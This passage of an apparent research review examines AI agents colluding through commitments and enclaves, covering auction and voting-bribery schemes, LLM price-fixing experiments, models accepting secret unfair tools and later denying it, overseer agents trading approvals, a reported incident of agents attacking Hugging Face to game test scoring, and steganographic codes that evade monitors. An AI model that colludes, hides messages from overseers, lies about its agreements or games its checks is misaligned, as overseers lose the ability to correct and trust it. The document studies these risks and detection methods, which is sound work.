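A party can gain an advantage by being the first to make a commitment that others must respond to. Economists call this party a Stackelberg leader. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how a leader can turn competing bidders into a cartel without paying them.

Suppose two identical items are for sale and three bidders want one each. They value an item at $60, $100 and $110, and all three know these values. Normally, the two bidders with the highest values each offer $60.01. They gain about $40 and $50, and the auctioneer receives about $120.

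The $110 bidder now commits to a program before anyone else. The program bids two cents if both rivals bind themselves to bid one cent, and $60.01 as usual otherwise. If the rivals agree, the $110 bidder wins one item and the rivals have equal chances of winning the other. The $60 bidder expects to gain about $30 instead of nothing, and the $100 bidder about $50 instead of $40. All three bidders prefer the deal, and the auctioneer gets three cents.

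The attack depends on bidders having fairly similar valuations. If the middle bidder valued an item at $130, she would gain about $70 in the normal auction but only $65 from the lottery, so she would refuse. In larger auctions, the leader can win over a few such bidders by promising them items outright. Landis and Schwartzbach find that the conditions for the attack almost always hold in large auctions when valuations are uniformly distributed and there are up to 53% more bidders than items. They also apply the attack to Ethereum's transaction fees, although users would still pay a base fee that the network destroys.

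The attack assumes that each bidder can read the others' commitments. If the bidders use public smart contracts, the auctioneer can read the commitments too and might cancel the sale. Agents in enclaves could show their programs only to each other, which would make the attack harder to notice.

Participants can also use commitments against each other. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, compare two escrow systems meant to do the same job. In one, a seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item she received and lose her deposit. The other resists such attacks. Checking for this weakness is computationally intractable in general, but feasible for games with two players who can see all of each other's moves. An assessor therefore can't assume a system is safe just because honest users get the right result.

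Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for the leader's position, perhaps by blocking other agents' messages. They cite experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the benefit of cooperation. They also warn about the intermediaries that run commitment systems. For example, the operator who orders transactions on a blockchain may see an agent's planned trade and place its own trade first. They base these concerns on blockchain markets and earlier experiments, and call for direct tests with AI agents.

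### Promises and threats

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe credible commitment as "dual-use". Agents that can credibly promise to erase private information are easier to trust, and those that can credibly promise to pay make trade easier. But extortion also depends on credible promises. Victims of ransomware, for example, are more likely to pay if they know payment will restore their files.

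Commitments can also cause unintended harm. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Such a threat deters an enemy because it is difficult to cancel, but that also means a false alarm could be disastrous. Hammond and colleagues point out that a commitment may be believable only if people cannot intervene, which gives principals a reason to hand over control.

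A general ban on commitment devices, like a ban on encumbered keys, would block useful promises along with harmful ones.

### What agents need before they can collude this way

Companies that want to fix prices can supply their agents with everything they need. Agents colluding against their principals would have to obtain it themselves:

- **Keys.** An agent must have access to a key that can place bids, cast votes or make payments. If the principal keeps a usable copy, the agent cannot promise that nobody will use it to break the deal.
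- **Funds.** The agent needs money for deposits, bribes or side payments, and usually for computing time.
- **Access to an enclave.** Someone has to rent the machine and install the program. If the agent relies on a language model outside the enclave, the company that runs the model may be able to see the negotiation.
- **Freedom from inspection.** An agent acting against its principal must prevent the principal from reading its messages or changing its program. An agent that is following orders to collude needs to hide only from outsiders.

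AI agents already have some of what they would need to enforce agreements through enclaves. Schlegel and Sun describe autonomous agents in enclaves as a practical deployment, citing a 2025 paper by Hu, Liu and Rong on "self-sovereign" AI agents and a 2025 Anthropic technical report on confidential inference. Confidential inference uses enclaves to protect users' data and model weights while a model runs, but it doesn't give an agent money or a signing key. In 2026, Bottazzi and Park ran their negotiation experiment outside an enclave to save time and money, so it is not a deployment either. These sources are much better evidence that models can run in enclaves than that agents use enclaves to make binding deals with each other.

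NDAI agreements could let a disloyal agent avoid inspection, which it would otherwise struggle to do. The principals receive no transcript if the negotiation fails, and see only the final agreement if it succeeds. A company that uses such a system to protect its secrets therefore cannot check afterwards how its own agent behaved. Bottazzi and Park note that this would also prevent researchers from scoring what an agent disclosed in a real enclave.

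## Assessing markets, AI-run votes and AI overseers

AI agents have a use for an enclave only if they are willing to collude, have something to pay each other with, and cannot already rely on each other's promises. Pricing agents, agents that vote in DAOs and agents that review other agents' work differ on the last two conditions. The most direct evidence on willingness comes from games.

### Offers of a secret advantage

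In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models an optional advantage over the other players in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge a claim, and losing a challenge brings a player closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also briefly freeze their neighbours.

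One optional tool was a private message channel for two players. The other gave the pair secret hints, such as advice not to challenge each other. An agent that accepted a tool chose a partner, who received a separate invitation. The tool worked only if both agreed, and refusing carried no stated penalty.

The basic offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Acceptance did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but 97% of the time it chose Claude as its partner, which turned it down. Only 3% of the offers therefore produced an alliance.

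Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer in five ways. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the private channel.

| Wording of the offer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: secret and unfair | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral: private and exclusive, with no mention of unfairness | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| No mention that the game's designer is offering the tool | 52% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
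| No explicit label of unfairness | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ethical concerns added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% |

Both models that refused the basic offer often accepted the neutral one. A briber has no reason to describe his offer as unfair, so the neutral wording is the better guide to what he could achieve.

As a control, the researchers offered analysis and guidance tools that every player could use equally. Ten models accepted these at least 95% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them, so it was refusing the unfair advantage rather than tools in general. Claude refused even the fair tools, which makes its refusal of the basic offer harder to interpret. Under neutral wording, however, both models accepted the secret tools more often than harmless ones, so they were not agreeing to everything.

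When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted every offer of the channel. The eight open-weight models accepted as often as before.

A later revision of the study added four newer models. When the offer called the channel unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 6% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 10%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 0% and Claude Opus 5 in 100%. All four accepted it every time under neutral wording. The researchers later asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases the agent denied it, almost always after learning that the observer could not check the record. An assessor therefore shouldn't rely on agents' reports of their own agreements.

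Four small models also played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners challenged 30.7% of the time with a private channel and 97.6% of the time without it. With the channel, their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. About 74% of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. Nothing enforced these pacts, but the drop in challenges suggests that the partners mostly kept them. They played dozens of games in a row, so a partner who broke a pact would have faced the same player again.

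### Markets

Sellers and bidders can pay each other with a share of the extra profit from collusion. Whether they need an enclave depends on how often they meet and how easily they can see each other's prices.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market with four sellers over 200 periods. Each seller used a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with its reasoning set as low as possible. The agents saw the prices of the last 20 periods and their own sales and profits, but they could not communicate. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The price would be 1.33 under competition and 2.05 if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Lee measured collusion by profit:

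Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit, so Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times. Markets with four Claude agents earned profits 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 72% for four Gemini agents and 24% for four DeepSeek agents. Four GPT agents gained nothing, because they raised prices past the monopoly level and lost customers. Of the mixed markets, only the one with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

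The agents had little need for enforcement. Lee's demand formula implies that a seller could raise its profit for one period from 0.201 to about 0.355 by undercutting three rivals who charge the monopoly price. If the rivals then competed forever, it would earn 0.082 per period. The threat of that punishment is enough to sustain the monopoly price if δ, the weight on next period's profit, is at least

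(0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.082) ≈ 0.56

Sellers who change prices every day easily meet this condition, but the agents didn't always punish cheating. In mixed markets, Gemini agents set a high price and responded only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them, while DeepSeek and Claude agents charged a few cents less and earned more.

How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins all the customers. Agents that saw their own and their rivals' recent prices and set a new price each period could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead received summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 periods. Older pricing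 algorithms usually competed in this market. Among pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 of 21 ended in the competitive range after ten million periods.

High prices alone are weak evidence of a cartel. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried two market games but could not use the results. New agents did not start out competing, so it was unclear whether later agents were maintaining a cartel or just repeating earlier prices.

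Under antitrust law, collusion is generally illegal only if there is an agreement, as Lee notes. A firm whose agents keep prices high without an agreement therefore has a reason to avoid enclaves, since an attested price-fixing program would be a written agreement. The firm might still want an enclave when sellers differ in patience. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that such differences undermine collusion, because the less patient seller has more to gain from cutting its price now. A program that blocks low bids would prevent that price cut.

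In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers' agents colluded more when they could exchange messages, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight reduced collusion, but agents under urgent pressure could keep coordinating prices despite it. The agents used ordinary messages, which gave them no way to enforce a seller's promises.

None of these experiments gave agents an enforceable agreement to fix prices, but two related studies used enforcement or contracts for other purposes. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) ran 90 simulations of two-firm markets under each set of rules and found that an outside enforcement system reduced collusion, while a ban written into the prompt did not. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents negotiate contracts in a bargaining task to test whether this improved cooperation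 between unequal parties. An obvious next experiment would let sellers' agents sign such a contract to fix prices.

### Votes cast by AI delegates

The best-documented use of AI delegates is in Event Horizon, the voting pool on Arbitrum. Goverland, which makes an app for DAO voting, reports that Arbitrum's members delegated 7 million ARB tokens from the treasury to the pool for one year from September 2024. Those tokens supplied almost all of the pool's voting power and made it the DAO's 19th-largest delegate.

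The aim was to involve thousands of people who had few tokens of their own. In a forum post called *The mission*, Event Horizon reported an average of only 10 to 15 voters per proposal in the first six months. It then introduced AI agents that vote for their users. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, an overview on a personal website, reports more than 200 agents at the peak and 80 to 90 AI votes per proposal.

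If all participants had equal weight, each of the 15 voters would direct about 467,000 ARB, and each of the 85 AI agents would direct about 82,000. A briber could win the whole pool by bribing 8 of the 15 voters or 43 of the 85 agents. The tokens belonged to the treasury, so the people and agents directing them risked little of their own money, like the delegates discussed earlier.

The change angered some of Arbitrum's delegates because the DAO had not approved it. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate voted to end the scheme and return the tokens, while another preferred to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB. *Lessons Learned* reports that the delegation expired around September 2025 without renewal, effectively ending the project. The last claim is slightly overstated, since Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) shows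 Event Horizon's pool voting in an Arbitrum council election that closed that December. The record does not show how many of the pool's voters were AI agents.

Searches in October 2026 found no count of AI votes across DAOs. *Lessons Learned* also describes a plan by NEAR, a blockchain project, to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually an AI chief executive. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI decision maker on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs but cast no live votes. AI delegates have voted in at least one large DAO, but there is no good evidence that they decide many votes in 2026.

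A user can bind her AI delegate's vote much as she would bind her own. Event Horizon's *Agentic governance* explains that its agents base their votes on the user's preferences, the proposal and the forum discussion. To sell a vote, the user could change her preferences to suit the briber, but she could also change them back before voting closes. An encumbered voting key would prevent her from backing out, since the program holding it could sign the agreed ballot whatever the model recommended.

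In a shared pool, the briber must also check which key casts the final ballot. If the users' agents only vote on how the pool should vote, a binding agreement with one user covers only her share of that internal vote. Whoever controls the pool's own key could override the result or sell the entire bloc. A single deal with the operator might then be cheaper than deals with 43 agents.

It is much harder for an agent to bind its principal's vote without permission. Like any colluding agent, it would need the key and enclave access, but it would also have to stop the principal from casting a different ballot or replacing the agent's ballot before the deadline.

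A dishonest campaigner may be able to sway AI delegates without paying them, by posting misleading comments in the forums they read. Agents running on the same model might all respond in a similar way. Persuasion could therefore be cheaper than bribery, although this is an inference. One principal could also gain influence by creating more agents, unless their number is limited. In *Event Horizon Updates*, the company accepts that agents should exist on a per-person or per-organization basis.

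### AI overseers

Developers increasingly use AI agents to check other agents' work. If two agents review each other, they can collude without money by trading favourable reviews. A reviewer that never needs anything from the agent it checks would collude only in return for some other benefit.

Cahyono's main experiment used a task designed by Shi and co-authors, in which two agents repeatedly check each other's work. Under the task's rule, an agent may approve the work only after receiving a complete record of it, but the agents have no way to send a record that long. Each agent is rewarded for judging the work correctly, and approval is usually correct, so the reward encourages agents to break the rule. Cahyono reports that Shi and co-authors saw mutual approval in 94% of runs across ten models.

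To test whether this behaviour would outlast its cause, he saved 45 histories in which mutual approval had already formed, 15 for each of three models, then changed one condition at a time.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

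The percentages show how often both agents approved work that neither could properly verify. Replacing one agent while the reward continued did not solve the problem. When the replacement was a different model, mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. An operator who removes one agent may therefore also need to change the reward or reset the remaining agent's memory.

Collusion is a rather strong word for this behaviour, because the agents had learned to ignore a rule rather than to knowingly approve bad work. They could follow the rule only by rejecting everything, and the work was usually sound. When Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faulty work, agents with a history of mutual approval accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

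The experiment also didn't test trust between agents. Each agent earned its reward through its own judgement and gained nothing from its partner's approval, so it didn't need its partner to keep a promise, and an enclave would have had nothing to enforce.

*PROVE* (2026), which trained agents to follow the verification rule, reports a closer case. In the one collusive round that remained, an agent had decided to accept its partner's work if the partner accepted its own. In the next round, both agents rejected each other's work. If the approvals were signed messages, an enclave could make such an exchange binding. A binding exchange would matter most to reviewers who expect to meet only once. Neither study gave the agents this option.

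### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of unplanned coordination occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the case for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software repository. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used it as an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

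Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

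The agents divided the work without a formal contract. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and agents developed rules for holding or vetoing actions that might disrupt shared equipment. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents took part in the attack because they believed the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help "peers".

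This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale without enclaves. But coordination was easy for these agents because they came from one developer, many faced the same problem, and any method of passing the test could help all of them. An agent that shared a discovery lost little if others used it too.

The incident is weaker evidence on whether strangers need enclaves, since it did not involve agents of rival principals dividing money. Even so, cooperation sometimes depended on promises. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part in risky experiments. One ended its appeal with "please honor commit", but it had no way to enforce the commitment. Coordination also sometimes broke down into conflict. An enforceable agreement might have helped in such cases, and would probably help more among agents with competing interests.

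The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and their data left out a small part of the activity. These problems are unlikely to overturn the main finding, since the messages themselves show extensive cooperation.

Neither the METR investigation nor any of the experiments above reports AI agents colluding through an enclave.

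### One company's agents and strangers' agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organization governs all the agents. In the second, several organizations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on open networks where no central authority governs them.

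A company that runs all the agents can deny them signing keys, money and access to enclaves. It can also wipe their memories, which ended mutual approval in Cahyono's experiment. But the Hugging Face incident shows that this control can fail. Agents got into a computing environment that an outside customer had rented from a cloud provider, and later got administrator access to OpenAI's software repository. A colluding agent could look for an enclave in the same way, though it would still need a key or funds that the other party valued.

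On an open network, each principal can provide these things for her own agent. The agents may have no shared goal, no common employer and no reason to expect to meet again, which is when attestation and automatic payment are most useful. The operator of a shared marketplace can exclude agents that break its rules, but it may not control the machines on which the agents make their agreements.

| Target | Agents under one company | Agents of different principals |
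|---|---|---|
| Markets | The company can set all its prices itself, so its agents do not need a pact | An enclave could bind bidders for rare contracts or sellers who could hide discounts |
| Votes | Whoever controls the voting keys can direct every agent | An enclave could guarantee both the ballot and the bribe |
| Overseers | Shared goals or exchanged favours may be enough | An enclave could bind reviewers who would not otherwise trust each other |

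Votes are the easiest of the three to corrupt with existing enclave technology. A ballot is a short signed message, and the Dark DAO prototype already handles its sale. A pricing agreement requires control over every route to a sale, and a corrupt review may involve judgements that a simple program cannot check. For overseers, the greater immediate concern is that they may collude without an enclave, especially if one company uses similar agents to do the work and to review it. Hiring a reviewer from another company would reduce that risk, but the two agents would then be strangers, and an enclave could make a bribe between them credible.

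## Looking for collusion from outside the enclave

An enclave can hide an agreement, but the parties still have to act on it outside. A briber has to find sellers and pay them, the ballots he buys enter the tally, and a cartel's customers pay its prices. Unless someone breaks the hardware, a DAO or marketplace that suspects collusion has to work from traces like these:

| Evidence | What it can show | How colluders can blur it |
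|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Who gained, and roughly how much | Take less, or vary who wins |
| Timing | Accounts or agents that act together | Wait for random periods before acting |
| Money flows | Payments to voters or rival bidders | Pay late, in small sums or through other accounts |
| Network and ledger metadata | Which machines and accounts contact an enclave | Use fresh accounts and hide among lawful users |
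| Advertised bribes | That someone is buying, and the most he can have bought | Approach sellers privately |
| Informants | The terms of one deal | Tell each participant as little as possible |

All of this evidence can have innocent explanations. If three firms each had an equal chance of winning every contract, they would win 12 contracts in a fixed rotation about once in 89,000 tries. But honest firms may also take turns, because a firm that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid for the next one. A cartel can also avoid the pattern by having its program pick the winners at random and share the profit later. The customer would then have to find the side payments or show that the prices were too high.

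### Traces on the ledger

The Dark DAO prototype runs on Oasis Sapphire. When Austgen and colleagues described it in November 2023, the sender and recipient of every Sapphire transaction were public. A first-time seller's four transactions, from creating her encumbered account to claiming the bribe, appear on the ledger. Her requests for signatures don't appear there because they are read-only calls.

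An observer who has found the Dark DAO's contract could therefore probably list the ordinary accounts that sellers used to reach it. The prototype needs a new contract for each proposal, so each vote would have its own list. If this inference is right, it weakens the claim that opacity hides the number of participants. The list would give only a rough count, because one person can open many accounts. It also wouldn't show which Ethereum addresses the sellers control or how many tokens those addresses hold.

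The observer could try to match accounts with addresses by comparing when each account was created with when tokens reached each address. Suppose sellers create five encumbered accounts an hour, and each seller moves her tokens to her new Ethereum address within the hour. Each account then has about five possible matches. If sellers instead wait for a random period of up to a week, each account has about 840. But a seller who needs to move her tokens before a proposal appears may not be able to wait that long.

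The seller leaves a money trail when she gets Sapphire's currency to pay her fees, possibly from an exchange that has her name on record, and another when she spends the bribe. An investigator with a court order could follow either trail to a person, though a payment doesn't show what it was for.

A company can keep similar records of its AI agents' network traffic. If an agent exchanges data with a rival's enclave for an hour and both firms raise their prices the next day, the company has a reason to investigate. But enclaves have many lawful uses, and colluding agents could send meaningless data all the time so that a real negotiation doesn't stand out.

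### Undercover buyers and sellers

An investigator can also enter the market under a false name. Austgen and colleagues concluded that if she poses as a briber, she learns only about the votes she buys, and her money subsidizes the scheme.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to sell their votes for $2 each. If an investigator posing as a briber buys 50 votes, she spends $100 and identifies 50 addresses. Buying all 1,000 would cost $2,000 and keep them from the real briber, but the payments would encourage more people to join before the next vote.

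Knowing the sellers' addresses may not help the DAO much. It could ban those addresses from future votes, but the sellers could move their tokens to new ones.

As a seller, the investigator sees the terms of the offer. If ballots are public, she can also look up how the briber used her vote and learn which side he supports. This would help if the advertisement didn't name a side, although a briber who expected undercover sellers could cast a few votes for the other side to confuse them.

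She can use the published bribes to work out an upper limit on the number of votes bought, without trading. If a briber has set aside $10,000 and pays $2 per vote, he can buy at most 5,000 votes, though he may have bought far fewer.

An informant who sold her vote can provide better evidence than an undercover seller, because she may know who recruited her. She can prove that she controls an encumbered address by having the wallet sign a message the investigator chooses. But she can't learn from the program who else sold, so she can't say how large the scheme is.

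### What voting blocs reveal

Where ballots are public, an investigator can look for groups that vote alike. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* proposes a measure of decentralization that treats voters with similar interests as a single bloc. Its simplest version uses min-entropy, which depends only on the largest bloc:

VBE = −log₂(tokens in the largest bloc / all tokens)

(The printed definition leaves out the minus sign, but the proof includes it.) A low score means one bloc holds a large share of the tokens.

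Suppose a DAO has ten members with 10 tokens each. If no two members have similar interests, the score is −log₂(0.1) = 3.32. If they form blocs of four, three and three, it is −log₂(0.4) = 1.32. If a briber then buys the votes of two members from the smaller blocs, the largest bloc grows to six members and the score falls to 0.74.

The score would also fall to 0.74 if the two members had joined the largest bloc because they found its arguments convincing. The formula uses only the sizes of the blocs, so it cannot distinguish bribery from agreement. People who follow an influential member to protect their reputations also form a bloc, as do people who never vote.

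Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so the researchers estimated them from voting records in 34 DAOs. Taking ten proposals at a time, they sorted voters into three blocs with K-means, a standard method for dividing data into a chosen number of groups. With three blocs, the largest holds at least a third of the tokens, so the score cannot exceed 1.58. The paper lists average scores for seven DAOs, and the last column below converts each into an approximate share for the largest bloc.

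| DAO | Average score | Largest bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | 50% |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | 53% |
| Nouns DAO | 0.88 | 54% |
| Gitcoin | 0.85 | 55% |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | 60% |
| Decentraland | 0.60 | 66% |
| Aave | 0.54 | 69% |

The researchers warn against using the scores to compare DAOs directly. They suggest tracking a single DAO over time and investigating sudden changes, but ordinary variation is large. Optimism's score has a standard deviation of 0.25, and a drop of that size from its average would mean the largest bloc had grown from about 50% to 60% of the tokens. A briber could therefore add a tenth of all tokens to the bloc without causing an unusual score.

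The researchers tested the measure on Uniswap's two rounds of voting. Members first hold a preliminary vote to discuss a proposal and build agreement, then vote on whether to adopt it. The average score fell from 0.78 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. The drop is good evidence that the measure detects alignment, but it also shows that a successful debate can lower the score just as a bribe can.

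Bribery can even raise the score, so an alarm that responds only to falling scores would miss some cases. Austgen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the score rises when a briber breaks up a larger bloc, such as the people who don't vote. Suppose holders of 60% of the tokens are inactive, 25% vote yes and 15% vote no. If a briber pays a third of the inactive holders to vote no, the proposal fails by 35% to 25%. The inactive bloc shrinks to 40%, which raises the score from 0.74 to 1.32.

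The blocs are more useful as a list of accounts to examine, because accounts that agree on everything may only share an outlook. A group of new addresses that agrees only when someone has advertised a bribe deserves more attention, especially if its members received their tokens shortly before the proposal appeared.

### A test for hidden codes

AI agents can leave much more detailed records than human voters, including the full prompts they received. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses these records to test whether one agent is following a code hidden in another's messages. The method rewords a message without changing its meaning, then replays the partner's prompt with the reworded message. If the code depends on the exact wording, the partner should act differently.

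An honest agent might also be sensitive to wording, so the method repeats the test with an outsider. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes. The result is

listening gap = D(partner) − D(outsider)

where D is the total variation distance between an agent's actions before and after the rewording. This is half the sum of the differences in their probabilities, ignoring signs. Suppose the partner keeps its price in 90% of replays with the original message and 30% with the reworded one, and otherwise lowers it. Its distance is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. If the outsider keeps its price half the time in both cases, its distance is 0, and the listening gap is 0.6.

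Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all using a DeepSeek model. In some markets, two of the sellers shared a code. If the first seller's message began with S, the second seller should keep its price, and if it began with L, the second should lower its price. A script wrote the first seller's messages, so their wording was equally innocuous with and without the code. For comparison, another AI model read every seller's messages and judged whether the market contained collusion.

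| Type of market (10 of each) | Listening gap | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.100 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and hidden code | 0.590 | 6 |
| Shared bonus, hidden code and stated intention | 0.480 when they agreed, 0.525 when they conflicted | 9 |

The gap was clearly above zero only where there was a code. The message reader flagged nine of the ten innocent markets because the sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the first seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

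These are strong results for a narrow task. The researcher told the agents which code to use, tested one model and one kind of market, and didn't let the agents adapt to the test. The method can't detect a code that depends on meaning, such as mentioning the weather to signal a price cut, because rewording a message doesn't change its topic. It also misses collusion that needs no code. Sellers who shared a bonus but sent neutral messages had a gap near zero.

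### Detection across company boundaries

Replaying a prompt requires access to the agent's records, which a rival company is unlikely to provide. Ghanem (2026) proposes a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. Steganalysis is the search for hidden messages in data that looks ordinary. The detector uses only the agents' messages, their timing and their tool calls (requests to other software), all of which an outsider might observe.

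The monitor combines five signals. The first is whether an agent's output helps predict a suspicious outcome, such as which firm wins a contract. The second comes from shuffling the agents' identities to test whether the real pattern of results could be due to chance. The other three are unusual wording, unusual timing and unusual sequences of tool calls. The monitor sets its alarm threshold using episodes known to be honest. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it picks the score that 1% of those episodes exceed. Ghanem also proposes testing the monitor against colluders who keep changing their code to avoid it.

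Nobody knows yet how well this would work. The paper labels its accuracy figures as illustrative placeholders, and they are not measurements. Its more useful contribution for now is a limit on any such detector, which follows from established theory:

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Here α is the false-alarm rate, and ε is the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour, a measure of how different they look to the monitor. If α is 1% and ε is 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of the collusion. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, ε can fall to a quarter of its value, which would lower the limit to 3.5%.

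Colluders usually have to send less information per message to keep ε small. That may not hinder them much, since naming the next winner among four bidders takes only two bits. They could also spread a message over several sessions, which Ghanem expects to defeat detectors that analyse each session separately.

### What disappears inside an enclave

Both methods assume that the monitor can see the agents' messages. If the agents negotiate inside an enclave, it loses most of what it needs:

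| Input | Method that uses it | What is left when agents talk inside an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Text of messages | Both | Nothing |
| Recorded prompts for replay | Listening gap | Nothing, unless a principal keeps a copy |
| Tool calls | Ghanem's detector | Only calls to services outside the enclave |
| Timing | Ghanem's detector | Only the times of traffic in and out |
| Bids, prices and votes | Both | Everything the market or DAO normally makes public |

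The listening gap can no longer be measured because there is no message to reword. Ghanem's detector could still examine results, so a monitor might notice that particular firms win too regularly. But the detector would lose the signals from wording, and the remaining timing data might show only that the agents had used an enclave.

### Conversations that look honest

Agents can also hide a conversation in messages that everyone can read. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove that if a dishonest sender produces every message as often as an honest one would, no test of the messages can tell the two apart better than chance. Watching the receiver's responses doesn't help either, provided the receiver always responds to a given message in the same way.

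Their experiment used a small language model to direct incident reports to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained a private bit that the receiver didn't need. To leak the bit, the sender generated up to 16 ordinary replies and sent the first one that a public decoding rule matched to the bit. The decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. With this sender, 98.6% of reports still reached the right destination, compared with 98.9% with an honest sender.

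General-purpose monitors did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the sender's method scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Small clues can add up over a long conversation. But Pandey and colleagues also tested a sender designed to keep the frequency of each message unchanged. It still conveyed the bit in 97.7% of rounds, while the informed monitor scored only 0.540.

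Two agents with a shared secret key can hide a conversation even more thoroughly. Suppose an agent normally begins half its messages with "Hi" and half with "Hello", in random order. For each message, it compares one secret bit with one random key bit, and writes "Hi" if they match or "Hello" if they differ. To send the secret bits 1 and 1 with the key bits 1 and 0, it writes "Hi" and then "Hello". Its partner uses the key to recover the secret bits, but everyone else sees the usual random mixture of greetings.

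If the key bits are truly random and the agents use each only once, no monitor that reads the messages can detect the code. In practice, agents would probably use a cipher to stretch a short key into many bits. The code is then undetectable as long as nobody can feasibly tell the cipher's output from random bits, which is a standard cryptographic assumption. Denamganaï notes that language models have made undetectable hidden messages practical, although the two parties must always share something that the monitor lacks. The agents could agree on a key in one short meeting inside an enclave.

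However, the agents must eventually use what they have told each other to do harm, and the effects may show in prices or votes. Suppose honest winning bids have a standard deviation of $10,000, and a cartel adds $2,000 to each. After 25 contracts, the average bid has a standard error of $2,000, so the increase could easily be chance. After 100 contracts, the standard error is $1,000 and the increase starts to stand out. If the cartel added $10,000 to each bid, four contracts would provide equally strong evidence, so a cartel can stay hidden for longer by adding less to each bid.

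This test needs a reliable estimate of the honest price. It can show that prices are too high but not that the agents communicated, since the pricing agents in Lee's simulations kept prices high without communicating. It is even less useful for a single treasury vote, which provides no series of results to average.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can accuse more honest agents than colluders. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are colluding. A detector catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. It flags 18 colluders and 49 honest agents, so only 18 of the 67 flagged agents, or 27%, are guilty. In general, if a share p of agents collude, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

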